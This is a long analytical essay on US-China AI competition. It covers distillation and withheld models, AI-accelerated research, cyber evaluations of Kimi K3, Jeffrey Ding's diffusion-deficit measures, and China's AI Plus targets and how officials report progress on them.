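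The practice is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic says Chinese companies have evaded its restrictions on a large scale. SCSP counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic has attributed to four Chinese companies, more than half of them to operators affiliated with Alibaba. These are Anthropic's allegations, and nobody else has verified the counts.

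It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats distillation as only part of the explanation, since Chinese labs publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognize. Test scores can't show how much distillation contributed, because a model that learned a skill from Claude and one that learned it independently may get the same score.

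The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to better American safeguards against distillation. If blocking distillation slowed the lab, then distillation had been helping it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. In the same week, Z.ai released a smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

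Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely heavily on it could end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. China could use distillation to stay four months behind indefinitely. That would satisfy the third premise, which requires only that an American lead be brief.

### What withholding a model changes

The leader can make catching up harder by restricting access to its model. The easiest way for rivals to learn from a model is to collect millions of its answers, and a Chinese company would struggle to do that with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Rivals may still hire the people who build the model, and they still learn from its announcement what is possible, as they did from o1's.

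It also makes the gap harder to measure. CAISI's eight-month figure came from comparing publicly released models, so a stronger model that a company had not released would not have affected it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the public heard about it. scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back their most capable models in the summer of 2026, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

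tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One is homegrown, from China's own chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. They are interested in what would happen if American companies slowed down. The same distinction matters here, because today's gap is partly a result of how freely American companies let others use their models. A country that stopped sharing them might find that its lead was longer than anyone had measured.

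The diffusion school would point out that if the best model is withheld from all but a few partners, it adds to a country's frontier capability but does almost nothing for most of its firms. An American hospital without access, for example, gets no more benefit from the model than a Chinese hospital does.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The sprinters expect a permanent lead mainly because AI may soon do much of AI research. The lab with the best model would then improve it fastest, and a small lead would grow.

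Suppose Country B's labs follow the same path as Country A's, six months behind. Country A then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, so over the next six months it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. When B builds an equally good model and doubles its own speed, A is ahead by what used to be a year of progress. But B is still only six months behind in time, because at its new speed it will make that much progress in six months.

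If each new model speeds up research further, A's advantage in capability will keep growing while the calendar gap stays at six months. Being six months behind could then mean a much larger difference in capability than it does today. B would fall further behind on the calendar only if something slowed it down, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, or if A used its temporary advantage to stop it.

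Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a durable lead. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the real limits. They also expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. This is a good argument against a permanent lead, but a weaker answer to worries about what A might do in those six months.

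Public test scores show no clear sign of compounding so far. If each model sped up research more than the last, the frontier should rise faster every year, but on Epoch AI's index it has risen in a straight line since September 2024. That line is steeper than the 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before they answer, but a better method is enough to explain the difference. Acceleration could have only just begun, or it could be happening in models the public hasn't seen.

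One lab could also be pulling ahead even if the overall trend doesn't show it. The analyst scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year, against about 16 for Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese lab. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure falls to 18, so much of the difference depends on a single model whose score scaling01 had to infer. A lab can also improve faster because it has more chips or better researchers, even if AI isn't doing the research.

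Chinese labs may be getting some of the same help. scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 on a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. Such code lets researchers run their experiments faster. Chinese researchers can also write code with released American models, so those models may speed up research in both countries. The argument from self-improvement is therefore strongest if the leading labs keep their best models to themselves, because a withheld model speeds up only its owner's research. The labs had begun to withhold their best models by 2026.

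### Capabilities that need few users

Some capabilities would matter even if hardly anyone used them. If one team at an intelligence agency could read a rival's secret messages, the advantage would depend little on how widely the rest of the country used AI. No survey of AI use would reveal such a capability, so a government that tracked only Ding's indicators would miss it.

Hacking is a security skill in which the best models are clearly ahead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with leading American models in July. On 41 tasks involving known flaws in a web browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, but the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

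These gaps look large beside the near-tie on popular rankings, but they may close quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no defenders. The country with the best models seems to get a few months to find and repair its own weaknesses before others can exploit them, or to attack. Repairs also depend on diffusion, because banks, hospitals and phone companies have to install each fix after experts develop it. A country that is slow to spread new technology will stay exposed for longer.

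What a government could achieve in those months depends on military power as much as on AI. Arbel and Tokson say that a government could make a temporary military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralize China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. If they are right, a short lead could do serious harm without settling the competition. If a new capability did neutralize those forces, the third premise would fail, and high adoption in small firms would not make up for the loss.

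### Better models and more chips also help diffusion

Better models are often easier to spread, although frontier capability and diffusion have been treated as rivals in the debate so far. Suppose an office task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the task correctly about 35 percent of the time, so a manager would be foolish to rely on it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task correctly about 90 percent of the time. The firm might then adopt AI for that task without training its staff or changing its management.

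Running models for users also takes computing power, called *inference compute*. scaling01 points out that two countries with equally good models could still differ in how many copies they can run and how fast. A firm whose AI system is slow, expensive or often unavailable will use it less. Labs also have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers, because a chip can't do both at once.

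American chip policy therefore affects both measures. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The shortage of computing power could hold back Chinese users as well as Chinese research. Beijing has also contributed to the shortage. According to Brookings, it limited imports of an advanced Nvidia chip to favor China's own chipmakers, even after Washington relaxed its controls.

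More chips would not solve every problem. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that China has built large amounts of computing capacity but that not all of it is easy to use. Different Chinese chips often need different software, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one. This problem is closer to the obstacles Ding studies, because common standards and enough competent engineers would help remove it.

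Scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies toward models that are cheap to run. One method is *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. It cost up to 53 percent less, though on one test it cost 41 percent more. Distillation can also make AI cheaper, by giving a small model the few skills a particular factory needs, such as spotting scratches on phone cases.

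Countries can reach high adoption rates without building the most capable models, as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have, because their residents can use other countries' models. China's access to foreign models is less secure because American companies and officials can restrict it, so diffusion in China depends more on the quality of domestic models than it does in Singapore.

The overlap complicates any comparison between the United States and China. If American firms used AI more than Chinese firms, the reason might be better training and management, as Ding's theory predicts, or better models and more chips. An analyst would have to separate these causes before crediting the difference to diffusion capacity. Diffusion can also help advance frontier models, because paying customers finance further research.

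### Which future suits each measure

"Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) offers a useful way to organize these disagreements. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser under Joe Biden, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, published the essay in *Foreign Affairs* on January 27, 2026. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself) or reach limits for a while, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to catch up, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

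| Progress | Catching up | If China races for the frontier | If China does not race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Frontier capability. The winner may gain an enduring advantage. | Frontier capability. The United States leads alone and has to decide how to use its position. |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Both. Leads are short, but even a short one leaves the other side vulnerable. | Both. The United States has a brief window, and China spreads cheap versions of its breakthroughs. |
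| Limited and uneven | Hard | Both. The innovation race is long, and wide use becomes much more important. | Mostly diffusion. The United States has time to turn its lead into medicines and stronger industries. |
| Limited and uneven | Easy | Mostly diffusion, though each side still has to keep up in research. | Diffusion, as in the competition over 5G mobile networks. |

Sullivan and Feldman mostly use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a country's AI systems abroad, though they also want American industry and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The table's conclusions also apply to diffusion at home, except that worlds where catching up is easy may favor it even more than their essay suggests, because a country can do well at home without winning foreign customers.

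Someone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to care about a lead of a few months, even if rivals can copy the technology. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Someone who instead expects AI to reach limits can accept almost all of Ding's argument. Much of the dispute over how to measure the US–China competition is therefore about the future of the technology, which neither adoption surveys nor the history of machine tools can settle.

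The evidence on the second question, how hard it is to catch up, is mixed. China has stayed within months of the frontier for years, so catching up can't be very hard. But it has had help from American models and from American chips in foreign data centers, and both were becoming harder to get by late 2026. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that governments can make catching up easier or harder. They suggest that a model may be easy to copy while the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are much harder to reproduce.

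China's strategy is also hard to classify. Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing mainly for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, but they also want to build world-class models. Moonshot probably would not have trained a model as large as Kimi K3 if it were content to stay well behind the leading models. A country can pursue both goals, and Chinese companies may differ in their aims.

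Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, check each policy against it, and hedge against the worlds in which the country would be most exposed. Someone who favors diffusion could follow this advice by spending most of the money on adoption and some on protecting a lead in frontier models. The right mix would depend on how likely each world is, which nobody knows well.

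Kahl and Mitre also want the United States to prepare for five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses, and to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety. They think the United States narrowly leads the first race and is in a much weaker position in the other four.

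Their second race shows that even for security, a lead at the frontier is useful only with some diffusion. American agencies, they write, lack early access to the latest models and buy technology slowly, while China's government pushes commercial technology into its armed forces. An American company might build the best model for finding flaws in military software, but the Pentagon might still be negotiating the contract when a Chinese lab released something similar. Only a few hundred people would need to use such a model, but they would have to be the right people and get it before the lead ran out.

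## How a country's capacity to spread technology is measured

People who think diffusion matters need a way to measure a country's capacity for it, preferably without waiting decades for the economic results. Invention is easier to measure because governments and companies publish figures for research budgets, patents and scientific papers. Good indicators of diffusion capacity take more work to find, as Ding told Johanna Costigan in an interview for ChinaFile. Analysts therefore tend to measure invention. In his testimony to a congressional commission on China, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) noted that the commission's last annual report had mentioned innovation 146 times and diffusion twice.

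### Ding's calculation

Ding's broadest measure uses the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks well over a hundred economies on dozens of indicators. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes the index every year. Ding derived the measure in three steps.

1. He picked out indicators of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms.
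2. He picked out indicators that go with diffusion capacity, such as the strength of the links between businesses and universities.
3. He averaged each country's world ranks within each group. A lower average is better.

| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. This is the diffusion deficit in its simplest form. An analyst who saw only the innovation rankings would conclude that the two countries are technological equals.

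The United States also does worse on diffusion than on innovation. Some drop is to be expected in both countries, because a country near the top of the world in one thing will usually rank lower in another. Ding's definition requires diffusion capacity to fall *well* short of innovation capacity, which leaves room for judgment. The best evidence in the table that China meets the definition is that its drop is more than twice as large as America's.

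### What an average of ranks can show

Ding did not choose or collect the indicators himself, so he could not tailor them to his theory. But he did choose how to sort them, and many could go in either group. WIPO (2020), the edition he used, ranked China first for the test scores of its 15-year-olds and listed formal training by firms among the country's strengths. Both seem relevant to a theory about ordinary skills. If a country averages 47th on ten diffusion indicators, adding an eleventh on which it ranks first improves the average to about 43rd.

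Another difficulty is that a simple average treats every indicator in a group as equally important, though a country's supply of engineers probably affects the spread of AI more than most other things WIPO measures. One very bad rank can also dominate the average. A country that ranks 10th on four indicators and 110th on a fifth has the same average as one that ranks 30th on all five, even though the first might need to fix only one problem and the second is mediocre at everything. China's ranks in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) varied this much, from first in the world on several indicators to 111th on the cost of dismissing workers.

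Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. In WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), the United States ranked third overall with 61.7 points and China tenth with 56.6, a gap of 5.1 points across seven places. Switzerland, in first place, led second-placed Sweden by 3.4 points, while only 1.1 points separated Finland from China, three places below it. A 20-place gap in diffusion could be large or small in practice, depending on how close the scores of the countries in between are.

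Those countries are mostly irrelevant to a comparison of China with the United States. If a dozen small European economies improved their universities' links with business, China's rank could fall by a dozen places even if nothing had changed in China or the United States. Comparing the two countries' scores on each indicator directly would avoid this problem.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) uses two historical cases to test the distinction between a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to spread technology. An observer relying on measures of innovation would have underrated the United States before 1914 and overrated the Soviet Union after 1950. One comparison of nine areas of technology found that the Soviet Union was the most successful country at pioneering innovations and the least successful at adopting them. The cases support the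 distinction, but they can't show whether an average of these particular diffusion indicators predicts anything, because indicators such as the Global Innovation Index did not exist in 1900 or 1960.

I would therefore read the two averages as a reason to suspect a deficit and look for more direct evidence.

 Ding offers several pieces of it.

### Universities, cloud software and older networks

| Indicator | Date of the data | United States | China |
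|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 159 | 29 |
| Firms' average rate of cloud adoption | 2018 | Over 85 percent | Less than half the American rate |
| AI papers written jointly by academic and industry researchers | 2015–2019 | Most in the world | Less than half the American number |
| World rank for access to and use of information and communications technology (ICT) | 2017 | 16th | 83rd |

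Ding uses the university count to answer people who point to China's huge number of computer science graduates. He argues that such totals mislead unless they take quality into account, and he treats one conference paper as a minimum sign that a university can train an average AI engineer. This is a strange test for a theory about ordinary engineers, because it measures research. A technical college that was excellent at teaching people to install AI in workshops would not be counted, and the mechanics' institutes that Ding credits with Britain's rise would probably have failed an equivalent test. The count also ignores how many students each university teaches. Still, the gap between 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones is large, and it suggests that in 2021 good AI teaching was available in many more places in America.

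Joint papers are a sign that knowledge moves between the people who develop a method and the people who could sell it. Ding told Costigan that the Chinese government hinders this exchange. Much research takes place in government institutes instead of under corporate sponsorship, and American law makes it easier to start a company based on university research. China's state news agency has listed weak exchange between universities and industry among five shortcomings in the country's AI workforce.

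Cloud adoption matters because firms often rent AI through cloud services. Ding attributes China's slow adoption partly to censorship and rules on where data must be stored, which made foreign services hard for small businesses to use. Large state-owned companies also hesitated to entrust their data to outsiders. But cloud adoption has become a less reliable measure of AI use since 2018. A factory that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers may be using AI heavily without renting any cloud services.

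The cloud and ICT figures also measure how far earlier technologies had spread, so Ding has to infer from them a country's capacity to spread the next one. That is reasonable if both depend on the same institutions and skills, but a country may be slow to adopt one technology for reasons that don't apply to another. China's low ICT rank, for example, might reflect access in poor rural areas more than its manufacturers' ability to use AI.

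### Whether the deficit has narrowed

China ranked tenth overall in the Global Innovation Index in 2025, up 25 places since 2013, according to China Daily's *China breaks into global innovation top 10* (2025). It kept that rank in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026). The United States ranked third in both years.

This is weak evidence about the deficit, because the overall rank combines innovation and diffusion, and China could have climbed by improving at either. WIPO also ranks countries separately on innovation inputs (China was 19th in 2025) and outputs (5th), but these categories don't match Ding's. The university and research-spending indicators that he counts as innovation capacity are both inputs in WIPO's index.

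The index's seven broad areas have the same problem. In WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024), China ranked lowest in institutions, at 44th, which had also been its worst area in 2020. That fits Ding's view that China's institutions lag behind its research. But China came fifth for infrastructure, which surely helps technology spread too, and the United States came 32nd in that area in 2025. Updating Ding's result properly would require sorting the 2026 edition's individual indicators as he sorted those of 2020. Even then, according to WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025), methodological issues affect direct comparisons between years' rankings.

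Ding's other figures all predate ChatGPT, so they are too old to show a recent change. He still cited the university count and the 2017 ICT rank in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, September 2024). The university figures are also too early to reflect one of China's main efforts to train more people. The education ministry approved a university major in AI in 2018, and students who started a four-year degree that autumn would have graduated in 2022. Ding told the commission in 2023 that it was too early to judge such efforts.

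China's diffusion capacity may have improved since then. In 2023 and 2024, Ding wrote about obstacles specific to the AI of the time, such as models that performed poorly in specialized industrial work and the high cost of adapting them. Models have since become much better and cheaper. Beijing also relaxed some draft rules from April 2023 that would have made developers verify their training data. The host of the Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether China's powerful technology companies and its enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. Free models remove a cost for small Chinese firms, but American firms can download them too, so the models may do less to close the gap between the countries.

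Other obstacles, such as low spending on education, take longer to remove. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. Ding suggests that education may get less money because its technological benefits take longer to appear. A government that shifted spending to education in 2025 would wait many years for the first students who benefited to enter the workforce.

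China could also get better at diffusion without reducing its deficit, because the deficit is the gap between its innovation capacity and its diffusion capacity, and its innovation capacity has been growing too. In September 2023 Ding told senators, quoting an article he had co-written, that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". By the first half of 2026 its best models were about four to eight months behind. If China has improved faster at building models than at spreading them, its deficit has widened even though its firms have become better at using AI. On the available evidence, China has probably become better at spreading AI, but nobody can say with much confidence whether the deficit has narrowed.

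### How the argument came to favor China

Ding introduced the deficit to show that Americans overrated China. In the 2024 essay, he concluded that China was far less likely to sustain its rise than one would expect from its patents and research budgets. He wanted Washington to worry less about being overtaken and more about how China might behave during a long economic slowdown. He also feared that exaggeration would lead to reckless policy, as it had in the Cold War, when Americans spent heavily to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. He told Costigan that some people in the US government probably agreed that many assessments were inflated but thought the exaggeration was necessary to motivate certain policies.

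*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), published by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, cites Ding's book for the view that wide deployment usually brings greater benefits than small improvements in models. But it draws a very different conclusion, arguing that China may already be years ahead on deployment. Its evidence includes 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and the adoption of DeepSeek by 260 hospitals.

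Two other works make the same contrast between the countries but don't reach that verdict. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China as betting on deployment at scale and the United States on the frontier. It still gives the United States a "meaningful overall lead", though a fragile one, and says China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that "America is building AI; China is deploying it", but he considers neither approach superior. A country's strategy is also weak evidence of its capacity, since governments often prioritize something because they are bad at it.

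Much of the apparent reversal arises because Ding mainly measures the institutions and skills that let technology spread, while Klaassen and McDonald measure AI already in use. Suppose a provincial government orders 50 hospitals to install an AI system. The number of hospitals with AI would rise by 50 within months, but the province's capacity to spread technology might not change. It may have no more people who can adapt the system to a particular ward, and the hospitals may wait for another order before they adopt anything else.

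Famous deployments can also give a false impression of the whole economy. Ding made this point about high-speed rail and mobile payments, which he regards as exceptions to China's generally slow adoption of digital technology. A 2020 report he cites found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Similarly, 260 hospitals are a small share of the tens of thousands in China. Klaassen and McDonald compare these examples with an average for the West, where they say only 40 percent of firms have built AI into their work. Because they give no equivalent figure for Chinese firms, their comparison doesn't establish which country has spread AI further.

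Some of Yang's evidence raises a different problem because it concerns the spread of Chinese models abroad. He mentions that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. This is a success for Alibaba, but Airbnb is an American company, so in Ding's sense it is diffusion in the United States.

Ding's critics have a good reply to the charge that they rely on exceptions. If China keeps deploying one technology after another on a huge scale, the exceptions eventually become evidence of a general ability. People who install and maintain the systems at an automated port can take that experience to their next job. Klaassen and McDonald point out that China has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States. China's workers may have many of the skills that matter for putting AI into factories, which a count of universities would not measure.

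Some of the disagreement is about facts. Relying on reports from 2019 and 2020, Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. Klaassen and McDonald write that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker, so Ding's description is out of date, at least on this indicator.

The two sides also disagree about how the Chinese state affects diffusion. Klaassen and McDonald think central direction helps China deploy technology quickly across whole sectors. Ding thinks the remains of central planning hinder the informal contacts through which knowledge spreads. Both could be right about different stages, since officials may be good at getting large organizations to install a system but bad at helping small firms find a use for it. A useful test would be whether small private firms keep adopting AI where the government offers them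 neither orders nor subsidies.

Public trust may be the most important thing missing from Ding's indicators. Trust is part of a country's capacity because workers and patients who distrust a system can refuse to use it or demand rules that slow its spread. China has the advantage on this measure. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. People may answer such questions less candidly in China, but that alone would not easily explain a 40-point difference.

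### Ding's view of the two countries

Since 2024, Ding has put more emphasis on America's weaknesses. He thinks the Trump administration has harmed the country's ability to spread AI, but this doesn't commit him to thinking that China leads, because a country can damage its diffusion capacity and still have more of it than its rival, especially if it started well ahead. His view is also consistent with his earlier work, in which he treats diffusion capacity as something governments can build up or run down. In the 2024 essay, he names human capital, openness to trade and institutions that encourage technology transfer among the things that determine how fast a country adopts technology. By that reasoning, a government that kept out foreign engineers or weakened its universities would reduce the country's capacity to spread AI even while AI use was rising.

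His newest indicator dates from 2021, too early to show such a decline. He therefore bases his judgment of the Trump administration on his theory of what helps technology spread, not on a new measurement. Surveys of AI use would also be slow to show the damage. If an American university loses its AI teachers in 2026, local firms can keep using the systems they already have, and may notice the loss only when they need someone to install the next one.

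## Government policies for deploying AI in China and the United States

If Ding is right that governments can strengthen or weaken diffusion capacity, policy should indicate changes earlier than surveys of AI use do. China's policy is more explicit. Since 2024 its leaders have told ministries and provinces to deploy AI, and have set deadlines and percentage targets for some of their goals. The American government also says it wants faster adoption, but it leaves most of the work to companies.

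### From catching up to AI Plus

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing loosens its control over technology companies when it thinks China is behind and tightens it when it thinks China is strong. In late 2022 it had several reasons to loosen control. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers trailed American ones, Washington had just restricted exports of advanced chips, and China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Officials softened their draft rules on generative AI, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, gained influence over AI policy alongside the internet regulator.

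AI Plus first appeared in the Chinese government's annual work report in March 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the details in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which it addressed to every province and ministry. In January 2026, eight agencies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

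In March 2026 China's national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The plan binds government bodies across the country, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*. Local governments must write their own arrangements to fit it, and central funds go first to the projects it names.

One of the plan's targets is for core digital industries to grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030, according to China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. This target is closer to leading-sector theory than to Ding's theory, because it measures the size of the industries that produce digital technology. Those industries could grow quickly while farms and small workshops hardly changed.

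### What the 70 percent target counts

People often misreport the best-known figure in AI Plus, 70 percent. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes it as 70 percent AI adoption across key sectors by 2027. Others simplify this further, writing that 70 percent of the economy must adopt AI.

China's State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals are mostly consumer products, and the State Council's examples are internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Intelligent agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

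The State Council also wants AI to achieve "broad and deep integration" with six fields by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (which includes work, schools and health care), governance, and global cooperation. It set no numerical target for this integration. Global cooperation mostly concerns other countries, so an adoption percentage across all six fields would make little sense.

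A family that bought an AI phone might therefore count toward the 70 percent, while a steelworks that had used an older camera system for ten years to find cracks might not.

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research center, pointed out that Beijing also gave no guidance on how to measure the penetration rate. It could be a share of the devices sold in a year, of the devices in use, or of the people and firms that own at least one. These shares can differ widely. If 70 percent of the phones sold in China in 2027 had AI features, no older phones had them, and people replaced a fifth of their phones each year, the rate would be 70 percent of phones sold but only 14 percent of phones in use. Neither figure would show whether owners used the features.

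Agents are even harder to count. One company might run a single agent for all its paperwork and another might run a thousand small ones, so a penetration rate for agents has to be based on something else, such as the share of firms or users that use them.

The target's vagueness has some advantages for Beijing. Provinces with very different economies can each find a way to contribute, and the short deadline gives them a reason to start immediately. But officials who can choose the denominator after the fact can usually find one that makes them look successful. If Beijing announces in 2027 that it has met the target, foreign analysts will learn little about diffusion unless it also publishes how it measured the result.

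### How a target reaches a factory

In an April 2026 working paper, *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*, Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School and Harvard research fellow Hao Chen describe a four-part process by which central policy reaches the factory floor. They argue that China treats AI as an input into production, above all the production of physical goods. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarizes the paper, and Chen discussed it with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia.

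1. **Central guidance.** Leaders in Beijing name the technologies and industries they care about.
2. **Local governments.** Provinces and cities turn the guidance into plans and mandates of their own. Chongqing, for instance, has a five-year AI plan that emphasizes robots and agents for particular industries.
3. **State investment.** More than 2,000 government guidance funds, which invest public money in favored industries, channel trillions of yuan into fields such as semiconductors and robots. Rithmire and Chen call this arrangement the "investor-state".
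4. **First customers.** Large manufacturers take early products into their factories, which gives a young supplier revenue and a place to find out what goes wrong.

Their main example is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, a center of car manufacturing, invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the local supply chain. UBTECH also received land grants and had industrial customers nearby. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

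This is an impressive manufacturing achievement but weaker evidence of diffusion, because a factory can own a robot that does little useful work. Chen himself told the institute that UBTECH's robots still need much improvement. They have trouble with precise hand movements, and text-trained models are poor at judging distance or predicting where a moving object will go.

First customers matter most while a product is still this unreliable, because a private firm with thin margins has good reason to wait for a better version. The Chinese state can push the companies it owns to adopt early, and MIIT asks the largest of them to "pioneer and experiment" before small firms copy what works.

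China's approach to AI deployment differs from Soviet central planning. By early 2026 the internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, and state-linked organizations accounted for only about a quarter of them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* argues that the government acts as an investor, regulator and buyer, in ways that are often not coercive. Unlike a Soviet manager, a Chinese parts supplier may receive a subsidy, face a local competitor and have a large customer that expects it to modernize.

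However, guidance funds mainly help the companies that make AI products. Ding's theory gives more weight to the firms that adopt them, and some of China's lesser-known measures address those firms directly. MIIT encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of AI for businesses. It also sends teams of experts to industrial parks and wants to develop service companies with expertise in both AI and a particular industry. The State Council has called for AI education at every level of schooling and for more skills training. These programs come closest to skill infrastructure of anything in AI Plus, and their results will take the longest to appear.

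### What Chinese officials had reported by late 2026

Nearly all available progress reports come from the agencies that run the policy, usually through state media. Xinhua published the NDRC's figures in *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) and MIIT's in *China adds 34 factories to flagship smart factory list* (2026). Science and Technology Daily published figures from SASAC, the commission that oversees the central government's companies, in *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026).

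| Aim | Target for 2027 | What officials had reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices and agents | Over 70 percent penetration | Over 80 percent AI penetration in "key industries", a different measure |
| Industrial agents | 1,000 "high-level" agents | Over 1,000 in the 34 newest flagship factories |
| Industrial datasets | 100 of high quality | Over 1,000 from groups that central state companies belong to, in energy, transportation, low-carbon development and finance |
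| Uses of AI in manufacturing | 500 "typical" scenarios to popularize | About 100 "benchmark" scenarios at central state companies, across 20 sectors |
| National bases for testing AI applications | "A number", with no date | Over 30 |

Some of these targets look very easy to meet. If 34 factories have built 1,000 agents, about 30 each, a target of 1,000 for the whole country can't require much, unless most of those agents don't count as "high-level". The flagship factories also reported that their AI processes more than 300 million tokens (word fragments) a day, or about 300,000 per agent. That is roughly the length of two or three novels, which is modest for software that could run around the clock.

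The NDRC's 80 percent figure is the least informative, because the agency published no method with it. According to another official figure, reported in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), just over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Both figures could be accurate. The NDRC may have measured share of sales rather than share of firms, and the 30 percent of firms using AI could make 80 percent of sales. The agency may also have left out industries where AI is rare. Independent surveys are a better guide to adoption than either figure.

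At one test base, in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a center for industrial software, where it plans 20 demonstration projects that other manufacturers can copy. A good base could spare small firms much of the expensive trial and error. The NDRC counts more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories that use AI widely for jobs such as inspection and fault diagnosis, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

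SASAC's best example is a furnace at the state steelmaker Baowu, where AI controls the process from mixing the ingredients to drawing off the molten metal. The system reportedly earns Baowu tens of millions of yuan a year. That is a small sum for one of the world's largest steel companies, though the gains would add up if Baowu used the system in many furnaces.

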